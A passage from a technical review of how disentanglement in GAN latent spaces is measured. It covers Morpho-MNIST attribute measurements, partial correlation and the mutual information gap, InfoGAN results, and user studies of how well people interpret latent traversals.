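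This angle measures how far the rows have slid sideways, not how far the digit has turned. The two are the same for a single straight stroke, but turning a perfectly round 0 leaves its slant at zero. The InfoGAN paper described its second code as rotating digits. Such a code would therefore change the measured slant more for some digits than for others.

A digit's width and height are measured from a parallelogram whose sides slant at the angle $\alpha$, so that the digit's lean doesn't count as width. The parallelogram leaves out 1 per cent of the brightness at each edge, so a few stray pixels cannot enlarge it.

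The measurements mean little if the generated images don't look like digits, since even a smudge has a width and a height. Castro and colleagues suggest checking whether the measurements of generated images have the same joint distribution as those of real ones. In their comparison, the measurements of 10,000 images from an ordinary GAN with 64 latent coordinates showed no detectable difference from those of the test digits (p = 0.19), but those from a GAN with only two coordinates clearly differed. This check is worth making before testing individual coordinates, because no coordinate can control thickness if the generator hardly varies it.

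### Partial correlation

To relate these measurements to the codes, Castro and colleagues used partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between a code and an attribute after removing whatever the other codes predict linearly. It runs from −1 to 1. For an attribute $y$ and codes $c_1, \ldots, c_D$, let $P$ be the inverse of the covariance matrix of $(y, c_1, \ldots, c_D)$. The partial correlation of $y$ with $c_i$ is

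$$r_i = -\frac{P_{1,i+1}}{\sqrt{P_{11}\,P_{i+1,i+1}}}.$$

With two codes, the partial correlation with $c_2$ can be written in terms of ordinary correlations:

$$r_2 = \frac{r_{yc_2} - r_{yc_1}r_{c_1c_2}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{yc_1}^2)(1-r_{c_1c_2}^2)}}$$

Suppose thickness has a correlation of 0.8 with $c_1$ and 0.48 with $c_2$, and the codes have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation between thickness and $c_2$, controlling for $c_1$, is $0.48 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, so $c_2$ was related to thickness only because it tends to rise with $c_1$. The partial correlation between thickness and $c_1$, controlling for $c_2$, is 0.73.

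Partial correlation can also make a small side effect look large. Suppose the codes are independent with variance 1, and

$$\text{thickness} = 3 + 0.8\,c_1 + 0.3\,c_2 + e,$$

where $e$ is variation from other sources, with standard deviation 0.4. The second code accounts for only a tenth of the variance in thickness, and its ordinary correlation with thickness is 0.32. But its partial correlation is 0.60, because removing the effect of $c_1$ also removes most of the variation that $c_2$ had to compete with. The partial correlation for $c_1$ is 0.89. Castro and colleagues rescale the values separately for each attribute and advise comparing codes within an attribute's row of the table.

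The method captures only linear relationships. If a code thickened 7s and thinned 3s by the same amount, its correlation with thickness across all digits could be close to zero, even though every row of a traversal would show a change. For InfoGAN's ten-way code, Castro and colleagues treat each category as a separate binary variable and control only for the other codes.

### The mutual information gap

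Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), the lead of the most informative coordinate over the runner-up. Unlike partial correlation, it does not assume straight lines:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j; v_k)\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of attributes and $j^{(k)}$ is the most informative coordinate for attribute $v_k$. Dividing by the entropy $H(v_k)$ puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1.

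Suppose thickness has four equally likely levels, so its entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The table gives the information in two codes and the resulting gap.

| What the codes reveal | Information in $c_1$ | Information in $c_2$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ gives the exact level, $c_2$ nothing | 1.39 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $c_1$ gives the exact level, $c_2$ only whether it is one of the thicker two | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
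| $c_1$ gives the pair of levels, $c_2$ which of the pair | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the last row, the two codes together determine thickness exactly, but each carries the same amount of information about it, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero after a 45-degree rotation, when two coordinates carry equal information about thickness. Chen, Li and colleagues chose the gap partly to penalise such rotations, which do not change the total information.

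An attribute can have a high gap even if its leading code also changes other attributes. For example, if $c_1$ set both thickness and slant while $c_2$ affected neither, both attributes could score 1. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) lists the MIG among measures of compactness, which means that few coordinates encode each attribute, and notes that later variants such as MIG-sup add a test of modularity. Anyone using the MIG to judge a traversal still has to check what else changes along the row.

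The score also depends on the number of bins, since researchers usually estimate it by sorting values into bins. If a code shows only which quarter of the thickness range a digit falls in, it could score 1 with four bins. With sixteen equally full bins, the entropy doubles to 2.77 while the information stays at 1.39, so the score could be at most 0.5.

Correlated attributes can also lower the MIG. Suppose one code controls only thickness, another controls only height, and thick digits in a dataset tend to be tall. The height code then carries some information about thickness, which narrows the gap between it and the thickness code. In simulations with at least five factors, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that the MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. The paper attributes the fall to the correlation itself, not to a worse representation.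 According to *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024), the MIG can be below 1 even when the factors are independent and fully disentangled. It is therefore more useful for comparing models measured in the same way than as an absolute score.

### Codes read from real images and codes used to generate them

Partial correlations and MIG scores are computed from pairs of codes and attributes, which a researcher can get from an InfoGAN in two ways. The researcher can either give real digits to the network $Q$, record the codes it infers and measure the attributes of those digits, or draw codes from the prior, generate images from them and measure the attributes of those images.

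The first method tests how $Q$ interprets images, and the second tests how the codes affect the generator's output. $Q$ trains only on generated images, so it may be unreliable on real ones. Attributes also occur together in real images. For example, a digit 1 is narrow and has a short stroke, so a code that $Q$ uses to recognise 1s will correlate with width even if changing that code in the generator would not narrow a given digit.

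Sampled codes avoid this difficulty because the program draws each one independently of everything else, as in a randomised experiment. If thickness rises with $c_3$ across many generated images, then $c_3$ affects thickness, unless the trend is due to chance. This makes the second method the relevant one for traversals. It also works for an ordinary GAN, which has no $Q$. Measuring thickness and slant in a thousand images from such a GAN would test its raw coordinates directly, but Castro and colleagues used their ordinary GANs only to compare distributions.

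Datasets with known attributes, such as dSprites, label only their own images, so generated images have no labels. A program can still measure the attributes of a generated image.

### Three measured InfoGANs

Castro and colleagues trained three models for 20 passes through the data, without tuning the settings. Each model had a ten-way code, but the models differed in their other codes and their training images. The overall MIG is the average over the attributes. Each score in the last column uses 1,000 generated images.

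| Model | Other codes | Training digits | MIG, real digits | MIG, generated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-A | 2 continuous | plain | 0.0582 | 0.0641 |
| InfoGAN-B | 3 continuous | plain, thinned and thickened | 0.1748 | 0.1762 |
| InfoGAN-C | 2 continuous, 2 binary | plain, swollen and fractured | 0.0507 | – |

InfoGAN-A repeats the set-up of the original MNIST experiment. Slant was mostly in $c_3$, and one category of the ten-way code corresponded to the digit 1, with its narrow shape and short stroke. Thickness was highly entangled. This is a reason for some caution about unmeasured claims that a single input controls thickness, such as the one for G-GAN. A different training method might well produce a different result, though.

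The overall MIG of about 0.06 is low, even allowing for there being only two continuous codes for five shape attributes. If each of these codes captured a different attribute perfectly and no code revealed anything about the other three, the score would be 0.4. Codes that share an attribute can lower the score, but so can InfoGAN's unstructured noise, which can also change the strokes. If noise mainly controlled an attribute, every code would contain little information about it, so its gap would be small.

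Castro and colleagues trained InfoGAN-B on equal parts plain, thinned and thickened digits. Thinning reduced the stroke width by about 70 per cent, and thickening doubled it. They chose the version of each digit at random, which made thickness largely independent of the other attributes. They also gave the model a third continuous code.

Now $c_3$ carried most of the information about thickness, and $c_4$ carried most of the information about slant. (The caption to the published traversals swaps these two names, apparently by mistake.) Thickness had a much higher MIG than in InfoGAN-A. Slant had a lower MIG than thickness because the ten-way code had also picked up some of the information about slant. We cannot attribute the improvement to the extra code alone, because the training images also changed. The result does show that an InfoGAN can learn a separate code for thickness when thickness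 varies strongly and independently.

The thickness code, $c_3$, also correlated with height. Castro and colleagues explain that thicker digits tend to be taller, and their method of thickening digits makes this almost unavoidable. Widening a stroke from 3 pixels to 6 adds 1.5 pixels to both the top and bottom of the digit, making it about 3 pixels taller. This change stands out because most MNIST digits started at nearly the same height. To thicken a digit without making it taller, the generator would have to shrink its skeleton. Whether $c_3$ controls one attribute or two depends partly on the definition of height. Measuring height from the skeleton instead of the outer edge would remove much of the overlap.

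In InfoGAN-C, Castro and colleagues added two binary codes to test whether they would switch two local changes, swelling and fracturing, on and off. Swelling enlarges a small part of the stroke around a random point, and fracturing cuts three narrow breaks in it. Neither code controlled these changes to any useful extent. Each change appears at a different place on every digit, so a single code would have to represent a bulge or a break wherever it occurred, which is harder than making every stroke thicker.

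InfoGAN-C's overall MIG of 0.0507 may understate how well the model disentangled the five shape attributes. If that average also includes the two local changes, and they scored close to zero, the shape attributes averaged about 0.07, slightly above InfoGAN-A's score. However, Castro and colleagues took the partial correlations to suggest that the binary codes had made the ten-way code more entangled.

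For the first two models, real and generated digits gave almost identical tables of partial correlations and similar overall MIG scores, so the codes corresponded to largely the same attributes in $Q$ as in the generator. This match is not guaranteed, particularly for codes that $Q$ cannot recover accurately.

Each result comes from one trained model. Castro and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to other datasets or architectures, or "even to distinct runs of the same set-up". The warning matters because the random seed accounted for much of the variation in disentanglement scores among VAEs, and retuning greatly improved InfoGAN on dSprites. A larger study could train each version with, say, 20 seeds and report how often slant and thickness each get a code. The measurements are automatic, so training would take most of the computing time.

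More recent papers still use these tools, but for other kinds of generator. *LeapFactual* (2025) uses a flow model to change an image so that a classifier labels it differently, and reports the relative error in thickness, slant and the other measurements. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses the Morpho-MNIST software to make a dataset in which slant depends on the digit. In 80 per cent of the images, the average slant rises by 6 degrees per digit, from −27 degrees for a 0 to 27 degrees for a 9. The other images keep a natural slant. Researchers could also use such a dataset to test GAN coordinates when two attributes are known to be correlated.

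### Coordinates and class scores on Fashion-MNIST

Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, measured the effect of each of the 100 latent coordinates in a WGAN-GP trained to generate images of garments. They shifted one coordinate at a time by $m$ steps in each direction. At each step $k$, they used a small classifier, which assigns an image a probability for each of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, to record the probability $S^k$ of a given class.

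Their score, the averaged probability change ratio, adds up the changes between neighbouring steps. Because the intermediate values cancel, it essentially reduces to

$$\text{APCR} = \frac{|S^{m} - S^{0}| + |S^{-m} - S^{0}|}{2m}.$$

Suppose the probability of "dress" is 0.2 at the start, 0.7 after five steps up and 0.1 after five steps down. The score is $(0.5 + 0.1)/10 = 0.06$. A coordinate that turned a dress into a coat halfway along the row and back into a dress by the end would score close to zero for both classes.

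For each class, a few coordinates had high scores and most had low ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the importance of coordinates varies greatly. This is true of their generator, but it does not mean the coordinates are aligned with anything. Suppose the probability of "dress" depended on a single direction at a random angle to the 100 axes. The ten coordinates closest to that direction would account for about 44 per cent of its squared length, and many others would contribute almost nothing. A comparison with randomly rotated axes is needed to tell whether the coordinates' effects are more concentrated than chance would produce.

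Li and colleagues also ranked the coordinates by a second method. They gave each coordinate a weight between −1 and 1, shifted them all together in proportion to their weights, and adjusted the weights to change the class probability as much as possible. They penalised the length of the weight vector, which was meant to limit the number of large weights. This penalty does not by itself favour a few coordinates, because one weight of 1 gives the same length as a hundred weights of 0.1. They then used a threshold to remove the coordinates with small weights.

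In examples for bags and ankle boots, shifting the coordinates at the two ends of the ranking changed the images in opposite ways. Shifting the middle coordinate did almost nothing, which is unsurprising because a ranking from the most positive weight to the most negative usually has weights near zero in between.

Shifting the top five coordinates together worked better than shifting one. This would also happen if the class depended on a direction at a random angle to the coordinate axes. With 100 coordinates, shifting the best one by a unit would typically move the latent vector about 0.25 units along that direction, and shifting the best five by a unit each would move it about 1 unit. The result therefore suggests that garment class depends on several coordinates, and that the useful control is a direction rather than any single coordinate.

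The two methods chose similar coordinates, with an average overlap of 0.75, ranging from 1.0 for sandals to 0.4 for coats. The overlap for each class is a multiple of 0.1, which is consistent with lists of ten coordinates. Two random lists of ten from 100 would overlap by 0.1 on average, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of either method. But both methods use the same generator and classifier and are based on changes in the same class score, so their agreement is not evidence that a coordinate has a meaning people would recognise.

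Li and colleagues also pushed some coordinates to extreme values and found that images of different classes turned into the same few classes. They used this to convert one garment into another. Very wide traversals like these are weaker evidence of what the coordinates do at normal values.

The study identifies coordinates that affect a garment's class score, but it doesn't test whether any of them controls a single visible property, such as sleeve length. If a coordinate lengthens the sleeves of a T-shirt until the classifier labels it a pullover, the score changes sharply, but it might change just as sharply if the coordinate altered the neckline or the shade. If the coordinate lengthens the sleeves of a coat that still clearly looks like a coat, the score may not change at all.

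### The missing measurements for garments

No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have measured how single coordinates of a GAN trained on Fashion-MNIST change garment attributes. Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, come closest, but they judge the garments by eye. Their model, TC-GAN, is an InfoGAN with an added penalty that applies when the codes $Q$ recovers from generated images depend on one another.

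The Fashion-MNIST model had a ten-way code for garment type, one continuous code that the paper calls thickness, and 62 noise variables. Without the penalty, changing the thickness code sometimes changed the garment's type, but with the penalty the type stayed the same in the published grid. The paper reports a similar improvement on MNIST, where the rotation code no longer changed a digit's width or turned a 5 into a 0 or a 6.

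Wang and Yao run numerical tests only on dSprites because such tests need labels for every attribute. TC-GAN scored 0.98 for modularity there, against 0.56 for InfoGAN. But Morpho-MNIST can measure digits without labels, so it could be used to test the claim about rotation and width. In theory, the penalty cannot guarantee that each coordinate matches one attribute, because the remixing in Theorem 1 keeps independent codes independent. For garments, "thickness" is as vague as "fabric quantity", and either would have to be defined before it could be measured.

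Coordinates in other models have clearer names. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019), a later version of the paper by Luss and colleagues, names four coordinates of its Fashion-MNIST VAE: sleeve length, shoe mass, heel length and waist size. These names also come from looking at traversals. A program could probably measure all four properties from a garment's outline, as long as it applied each measure only to suitable classes.

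*Controllable Clothing* (2026) measures garments in photographs of people, for a system that shows customers how clothes would look on them. To find a garment's length, the program starts at the wearer's hip and moves towards the knee until it leaves the fabric. It classifies sleeve length by how far down the arm it still detects fabric. Fashion-MNIST would need a different starting point, since its product images generally don't show a hip or arm. For tops, a program might find the shoulders from the outline and follow each sleeve to its end, though a sleeve that lies against the body would be hard to tell apart from it at 28 by 28 pixels.

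## What people understand from traversals

The names of garment coordinates still come from people looking at traversals, so it matters how much people understand from them. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with two tasks in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. In one, people could often guess a coordinate's value by comparing pictures, without understanding what the coordinate meant. In the other, they moved sliders and watched the image change, which better indicated which models they could understand. The study included one GAN, an InfoGAN trained on MNIST, and people found it about as hard to control as an ordinary autoencoder.

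### Guessing a value and matching a target

In the single-coordinate task, participants judged from an image whether one coordinate had a low, medium or high value. The screen also showed either five traversals of that coordinate, with seven images each, or eight example images for each of the three levels. After each answer, the program showed the correct one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

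In the slider task, participants saw two images from the same model and tried to turn one into the other, using a slider for each coordinate. A percentage showed how closely the images matched. A question ended when the match reached 90 per cent, but participants could skip it after 30 seconds of active effort. The completion rate is the share of questions that participants solved.

To find out whether either task measures understanding, Ross and colleagues began with models whose interpretability they knew in advance. They used dSprites and a collection of their own called Sinelines, in which each curve is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave:

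$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. Each dataset had three models: one that used the true factors as its coordinates, an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE, the last two with five coordinates each. The mutual information gap was 1.00 for the true factors, 0.03 for the ordinary autoencoder on both datasets, and 0.09 and 0.15 for the VAE. If a task measures understanding, people should therefore do much better at it with the true factors than with the ordinary autoencoder.

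The 90 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Fifteen people did each version of each task on each dataset, working with all three models in random order. The table gives the share of questions they completed or answered correctly.

| Task | Dataset | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | dSprites | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
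| Sliders | Sinelines | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| One coordinate, example images | dSprites | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| One coordinate, example images | Sinelines | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00011. The difference in slider completion between the true factors and the autoencoder passed this threshold on both datasets, but no difference in the single-coordinate task did. With 15 people per group, such a strict threshold could miss real differences, but the direction of the differences was also inconsistent. On Sinelines, people did better with the autoencoder than with the true factors. Replacing the example images with traversals didn't help much. On dSprites, people then scored 0.60 with the true factors and 0.56 with the autoencoder.

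Even with the true factors, people failed to complete a quarter of the dSprites slider questions. A completion rate well below 1 therefore does not imply that the coordinates are hard to interpret.

### Matching pictures without interpreting the coordinate

Think-aloud interviews help explain the difference. In the single-coordinate task, one participant started to form hypotheses about what each coordinate meant, then found them irrelevant to the answer. Another matched the test image to the most similar pictures, which works even for a coordinate that nobody could name. On Sinelines, the autoencoder's low and high examples varied so little that matching was sometimes trivial.

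A coordinate with a simple meaning can also be hard to guess. The low and high ends of the rotation factor looked nearly identical, because a shape turned by almost a full circle ends up close to where it started. Changing the frequency of a sine wave barely changes how it looks if its amplitude is close to zero. When the coordinates were the true factors, people were nearly always right about shape, scale and slope, but did little better than chance on rotation and phase.

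The layout of the traversals also mattered. People struggled to judge horizontal position on dSprites when the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images, but they judged vertical position almost perfectly. A reader of a printed MNIST grid might similarly notice a digit growing taller more easily than one growing wider.

Participants in the single-coordinate task had to give a value rather than name an attribute, so people may still be able to name attributes from traversals. But a correct guess is poor evidence that they understand the coordinate.

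### InfoGAN and six other models of digits

For MNIST, Ross and colleagues used only the slider task, with 15 participants for each of seven models. Each participant was given seven questions, and a question counted as solved at 75 per cent agreement. The models included a β-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between coordinates. A semi-supervised version also received each digit's label during training, which gave it a separate control for the digit. For that model and InfoGAN, participants chose the digit category with unlabelled buttons.

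The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Model | Coordinates | Completion rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 (0.23) | 5.60 (1.62) |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 (0.31) | 5.87 (1.15) |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 (0.31) | 5.67 (1.30) |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 (0.26) | 5.00 (1.41) |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.73 (0.24) | 3.40 (1.54) |
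| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 (0.29) | 5.27 (1.73) |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.71 (0.29) | 4.40 (1.40) |

People completed about half of the InfoGAN questions, a proportion 0.13 higher than for the five-coordinate autoencoder. The standard error of that difference is about 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance. People completed fewer of the InfoGAN questions than of the β-TCVAE questions, but that difference could also easily be due to chance. The study did not include an ordinary GAN, so it cannot show whether InfoGAN's reward for readable codes made the coordinates easier to understand.

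The clearest contrast was between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model. Even between these two, the difference in completion narrowly missed the strict threshold (p = 0.0006), though the difference in accumulated error passed it. Accumulated error is the mismatch between the two images summed over the whole attempt, so it is lower for people who get close to the target quickly.

The semi-supervised model had the advantage that a person could use buttons to pick the right digit first and then adjust its style, but this is little evidence about its continuous coordinates. InfoGAN has similar buttons, but its categories match the digits only imperfectly. Several participants never used the buttons in either model, perhaps because the practice questions had none. This may have made InfoGAN look harder to understand than it was.

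Ross and colleagues kept only participants who solved at least one of the seven questions, so they needed 156 people to get 105 who qualified. They kept 88 per cent of those who tried the ten-coordinate semi-supervised model but only 42 per cent for the ten-coordinate autoencoder. Counting the excluded people as having solved nothing would lower the completion rates to about 0.62 for the semi-supervised model and 0.15 for the autoencoder. The exclusions therefore made the gap between these models look smaller than it was. InfoGAN's retention was between 42 and 88 per cent, so the same correction would put its completion rate between 0.21 and 0.45.

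### Pixel overlap as the target

The agreement percentage in the MNIST task was the number of pixels bright in both images divided by the number bright in either, after rounding every pixel to black or white. Suppose the participant's image contains a vertical stroke three pixels wide. If the target stroke covers the same three columns and one more, agreement is 75 per cent (3/4) and the question is solved. If the target stroke is also three pixels wide but is one pixel to the right, agreement is only 50 per cent (2/4). Most people would probably say the second pair looked more alike.

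Eight of the ten people who thought aloud while doing the MNIST task complained that the percentage did not match their sense of similarity, so someone who understood every slider could still struggle to reach the target.

Participants could also use the percentage to solve questions without understanding the sliders. Those who couldn't work out what the coordinates meant often moved one slider until the percentage peaked, then went on to the next. One participant found this so easy that they could have held a conversation at the same time.

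Such a search can be quicker with disentangled coordinates even if the person never notices what they control. Suppose two attributes differ from their targets by $a$ and $b$, and the mismatch between the images is $9a^2 + b^2$. If each slider controls one attribute, moving each to its best position once removes the mismatch. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the mismatch in terms of the slider errors $u$ and $v$ becomes

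$$5u^2 + 5v^2 - 8uv.$$

Setting the first slider to its best position now leaves $u = 0.8v$, and doing the same with the second then leaves $v = 0.8u$. Each further pass over the two sliders leaves 64 per cent of the error, so about a tenth remains after five passes. A higher completion rate could therefore come from an easier search rather than better understanding.

Ross and colleagues give good reasons to think that understanding also contributed. People improved most consistently over successive questions with the true factors and the semi-supervised models. Those who understood a slider also reported knowing which way to move it before they tried. Differences in image variety do not explain the ranking, although a model that produces less varied images might be easier to search. The semi-supervised model reproduced real digits more accurately than the plain β-TCVAE, which suggests that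 it could produce a wider variety, and people still did better with it.

### Names for the digit coordinates

The ten people who thought aloud could also type a name beside each slider. All were students recruited through computer science mailing lists. Each used an autoencoder, a β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. Five people used the five-coordinate versions and five used the ten-coordinate ones. The study has no names for InfoGAN's codes because none of the ten used that model.

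The most consistent names were for coordinates of the semi-supervised models. In the ten-coordinate version, all five people called coordinate 4 "thick" or "thickness". In the five-coordinate version, four of the five names for coordinate 2 referred to rotation or skew, and the fifth was "ccw", for counterclockwise. Agreement was weaker elsewhere. For example, the names for coordinate 1 of the five-coordinate version were "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus".

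Several of the names people gave the plain β-TCVAE's coordinates, such as "6-7", described one digit turning into another, which suggests that digit and style were still entangled. One person called one of its coordinates "thickness", while another called the same coordinate "closedness". On average, only about a fifth of the participants could name a given autoencoder coordinate. Still, one person named an autoencoder coordinate "thickness", so a published name based on a single viewer's opinion may not be one other viewers would choose.

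People also agreed about some coordinates that changed almost nothing, labelling them "nothing", "ignore" or "x", so agreement between viewers alone does not show that a coordinate controls an attribute. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* found a similar pattern in 2026, when 432 people judged what features of image-recognition networks represent.

 

That paper reports that judgements were most stable for features that reflected neither the meaning nor the appearance of an image, and least stable for features that reflected both.

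### Traversals attached to sliders

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) applied the slider task to a large GAN, StyleGAN2. Their 138 participants adjusted faces to match a target, using one to ten sliders that controlled GANSpace's leading components. Dang and colleagues removed the agreement percentage because some users in Ross and colleagues' study had watched it instead of the sliders.

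In half of the tasks, each slider showed a traversal of five preview images. The previews reduced the number of adjustments people made, but had no significant effect on their speed, their accuracy or how interpretable they found the sliders. Dang and colleagues concluded that previews helped people choose their next move but did not give them an in-depth understanding of the components.

Each additional slider raised the number of adjustments by about 19 per cent and cut the odds of a higher interpretability rating by about a third. The number of sliders may not be the only cause, because the extra sliders controlled lower-ranked components, which may have been harder to interpret, and tasks with more sliders always came later.

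### Describing GAN directions in free text

In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) showed people two BigGAN images of a scene and asked them to describe the main differences in their own words, in a sentence or two. One image was made by moving the other's latent vector along a random direction, a GANSpace component, or a layer-selective direction, which changes one layer's features as little as possible.

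There were 600 directions of each kind, and ten people described each direction. The table compares their descriptions using BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar the meanings are.

| Directions | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Layer-selective | 7.17 | 0.393 |

People agreed slightly less about GANSpace components than about random directions, in both wording and meaning. Layer-selective directions had the highest agreement in meaning but the lowest in wording, perhaps because people used a wider vocabulary for them. The differences are small, and the experiment did not include single coordinates. Each person saw the change in only one image, so agreement does not imply that a direction has the same effect on other images.

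To test that, Schwettmann and colleagues computed a direction for each word. They put the descriptions in a matrix $W$, with a 1 wherever a description contains a word, and the corresponding directions in a matrix $D$. The word directions are the rows of

$$E = (W^{\top}W + 100I)^{-1}W^{\top}D.$$

If "blue" were the only word and appeared in $n$ descriptions, its direction would be the sum of the $n$ directions described, divided by $n + 100$. With many words, the calculation also accounts for the other words in each description.

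New participants saw a starting image and four altered versions, and chose the version that matched a word. They were right 66 per cent of the time on new latent vectors, against 25 per cent for random guessing. When the direction came from descriptions of a different type of scene, accuracy fell to 39 per cent. This average contradicts the paper's claim that people still recognised the concept "a majority of the time".

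Among the most frequent words, accuracy averaged 79 per cent for attributes (nearly all colours or lighting), 64 per cent for objects and 47 per cent for geometry, such as size or angle. The geometry figure may be the most relevant to MNIST, whose greyscale digits vary mainly in shape.

Other studies ask only whether a direction is meaningful, and their results depend on how they count uncertain answers. *LatentCLR* (2021) reports that participants found 82 per cent of 32 BigGAN directions meaningful. On average, they answered "yes" for about 17 directions, or 54 per cent, and "no" for about six. The 82 per cent figure matches the share of directions that did not receive a "no", which includes the uncertain answers.

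### When viewers agree on one word

People agree most when naming single style channels inside StyleGAN2. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, which trains the generator together with an image classifier and selects the channels that most affect the classifier's decision. Participants watched four animations of one channel and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx channel except one, all the descriptions shared a word. For example, everyone used "glasses" for the leading channel of an age classifier. Fewer than half of the channels that Wu and colleagues' method selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2 had a word that everyone used.

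In a separate test, participants saw two animations of one channel and had to choose which of two further animations showed the same channel. With StylEx, they were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, repeated both user studies and also found the channels interpretable, although they could check the original model only for the age classifier.

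These results concern a few channels chosen for their effect on a classifier, not the GAN's inputs or its typical channels. The instructions also asked participants to describe only the most prominent change. If a channel added glasses and slightly aged the face, everyone might write "glasses" and leave out the ageing.

Automatic naming can hide entanglement in the same way. *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-vision, an early language model that accepted images, to describe traversals from VAEs. When a coordinate changed several attributes, the description usually covered only one. Having people or models list every change along a row would make such omissions easier to detect.

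## What a traversal leaves unshown about a model's representation

In a traversal, the researcher varies one latent coordinate and holds everything else fixed, including the random noise that some generators, such as StyleGAN, add inside their layers. Every difference between the images in a row is therefore an effect of that coordinate. If a 7 grows thicker across a single row, that is enough to show that the coordinate can thicken strokes.

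A traversal shows a coordinate's effect only for the starting vectors and values in its grid. Claims about a model's representation usually also cover images outside the grid, real photographs or the generator's internal workings, and those claims need other evidence.

### Starting vectors that respond differently

Suppose a coordinate of a Fashion-MNIST generator widens most garments. A shirt gets looser, but the legs of a pair of trousers widen until they meet, and the trousers become a dress. Someone who had seen only five rows of tops would call the coordinate "width". If a fifth of starting vectors respond in some other way, five random rows will include none of them 33 per cent of the time, and ten rows will include none 11 per cent of the time. An observer would need 59 rows without an exception to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that exceptions make up less than 5 per cent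 of starting vectors.

In *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022) moved three starting vectors for StyleGAN faces along the same "youth" direction. The first face changed little except in age, the second face's smile also changed, and the third face lost its glasses.

To examine many more rows than a printed grid can show, Jeong and colleagues ran classifiers for facial attributes along each row and fitted a straight line to each attribute's scores. The slope gives the size and sign of the change, and $R^2$ measures how closely the scores follow the line. They plotted every row separately, which exposes exceptions that an average would hide. Along a direction for smiling, for instance, the score for bags under the eyes fell in a few rows, where the faces turned out to gain glasses as they began to smile. The method can only catch side effects that change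 the score of at least one classifier.

### Effects that depend on a second coordinate

Even hundreds of rows change only one coordinate at a time. Take a generator in which

$$\text{thickness} = 3 + z_1 z_2 \text{ pixels}.$$

Raising $z_1$ thickens the strokes if $z_2$ is 1, thins them if $z_2$ is −1 and does nothing if $z_2$ is 0. The rows for $z_1$ would disagree, but they would not reveal which of the other coordinates was responsible. To find out, a researcher has to change two coordinates together and compare the result with changing each alone. If $T(a, b)$ is the thickness after raising the first coordinate by $a$ and the second by $b$, the interaction is

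$$T(a,b) - T(a,0) - T(0,b) + T(0,0).$$

Starting from $z_1 = z_2 = 0$, with $a = b = 1$, this gives $4 - 3 - 3 + 3 = 1$ pixel. The result would be zero if the two effects added up. It is better computed from a measured attribute than from pixels, because even perfect thickness and slant coordinates interact in the pixels. A generator with 64 coordinates has 2,016 pairs of them, too many to inspect by eye.

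A grid can show only one pair of coordinates at a time. Peebles and colleagues fine-tuned a generator of shoes with their penalty, then made a grid that varied the coordinate for switching between drawings and photographs along one side and another coordinate along the other. They could change a shoe's height without switching between drawing and photograph. The original generator did not allow such clean edits.

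### Values that training almost never supplied

A latent vector of 64 standard Gaussian coordinates has a typical length of about 8, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Setting one coordinate to 2 raises the typical length only to 8.2, but setting it to 8 raises it to 11.3, more than four standard deviations above 8. A uniform prior has a sharper limit, because training never uses values outside its interval.

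Extreme values can also make a coordinate look more consistent than it is. In experiments by Voynov and Babenko and by Li and colleagues, very large shifts made different starting images look alike. The last column of a traversal grid with such shifts would look consistent only because the generator had lost most of its variety.

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, avoid the problem by keeping the length of the latent vector constant. Applied to coordinate $i$, their path is

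$$z(\theta) = \|z_0\|\,(u\cos\theta + e_i\sin\theta),$$

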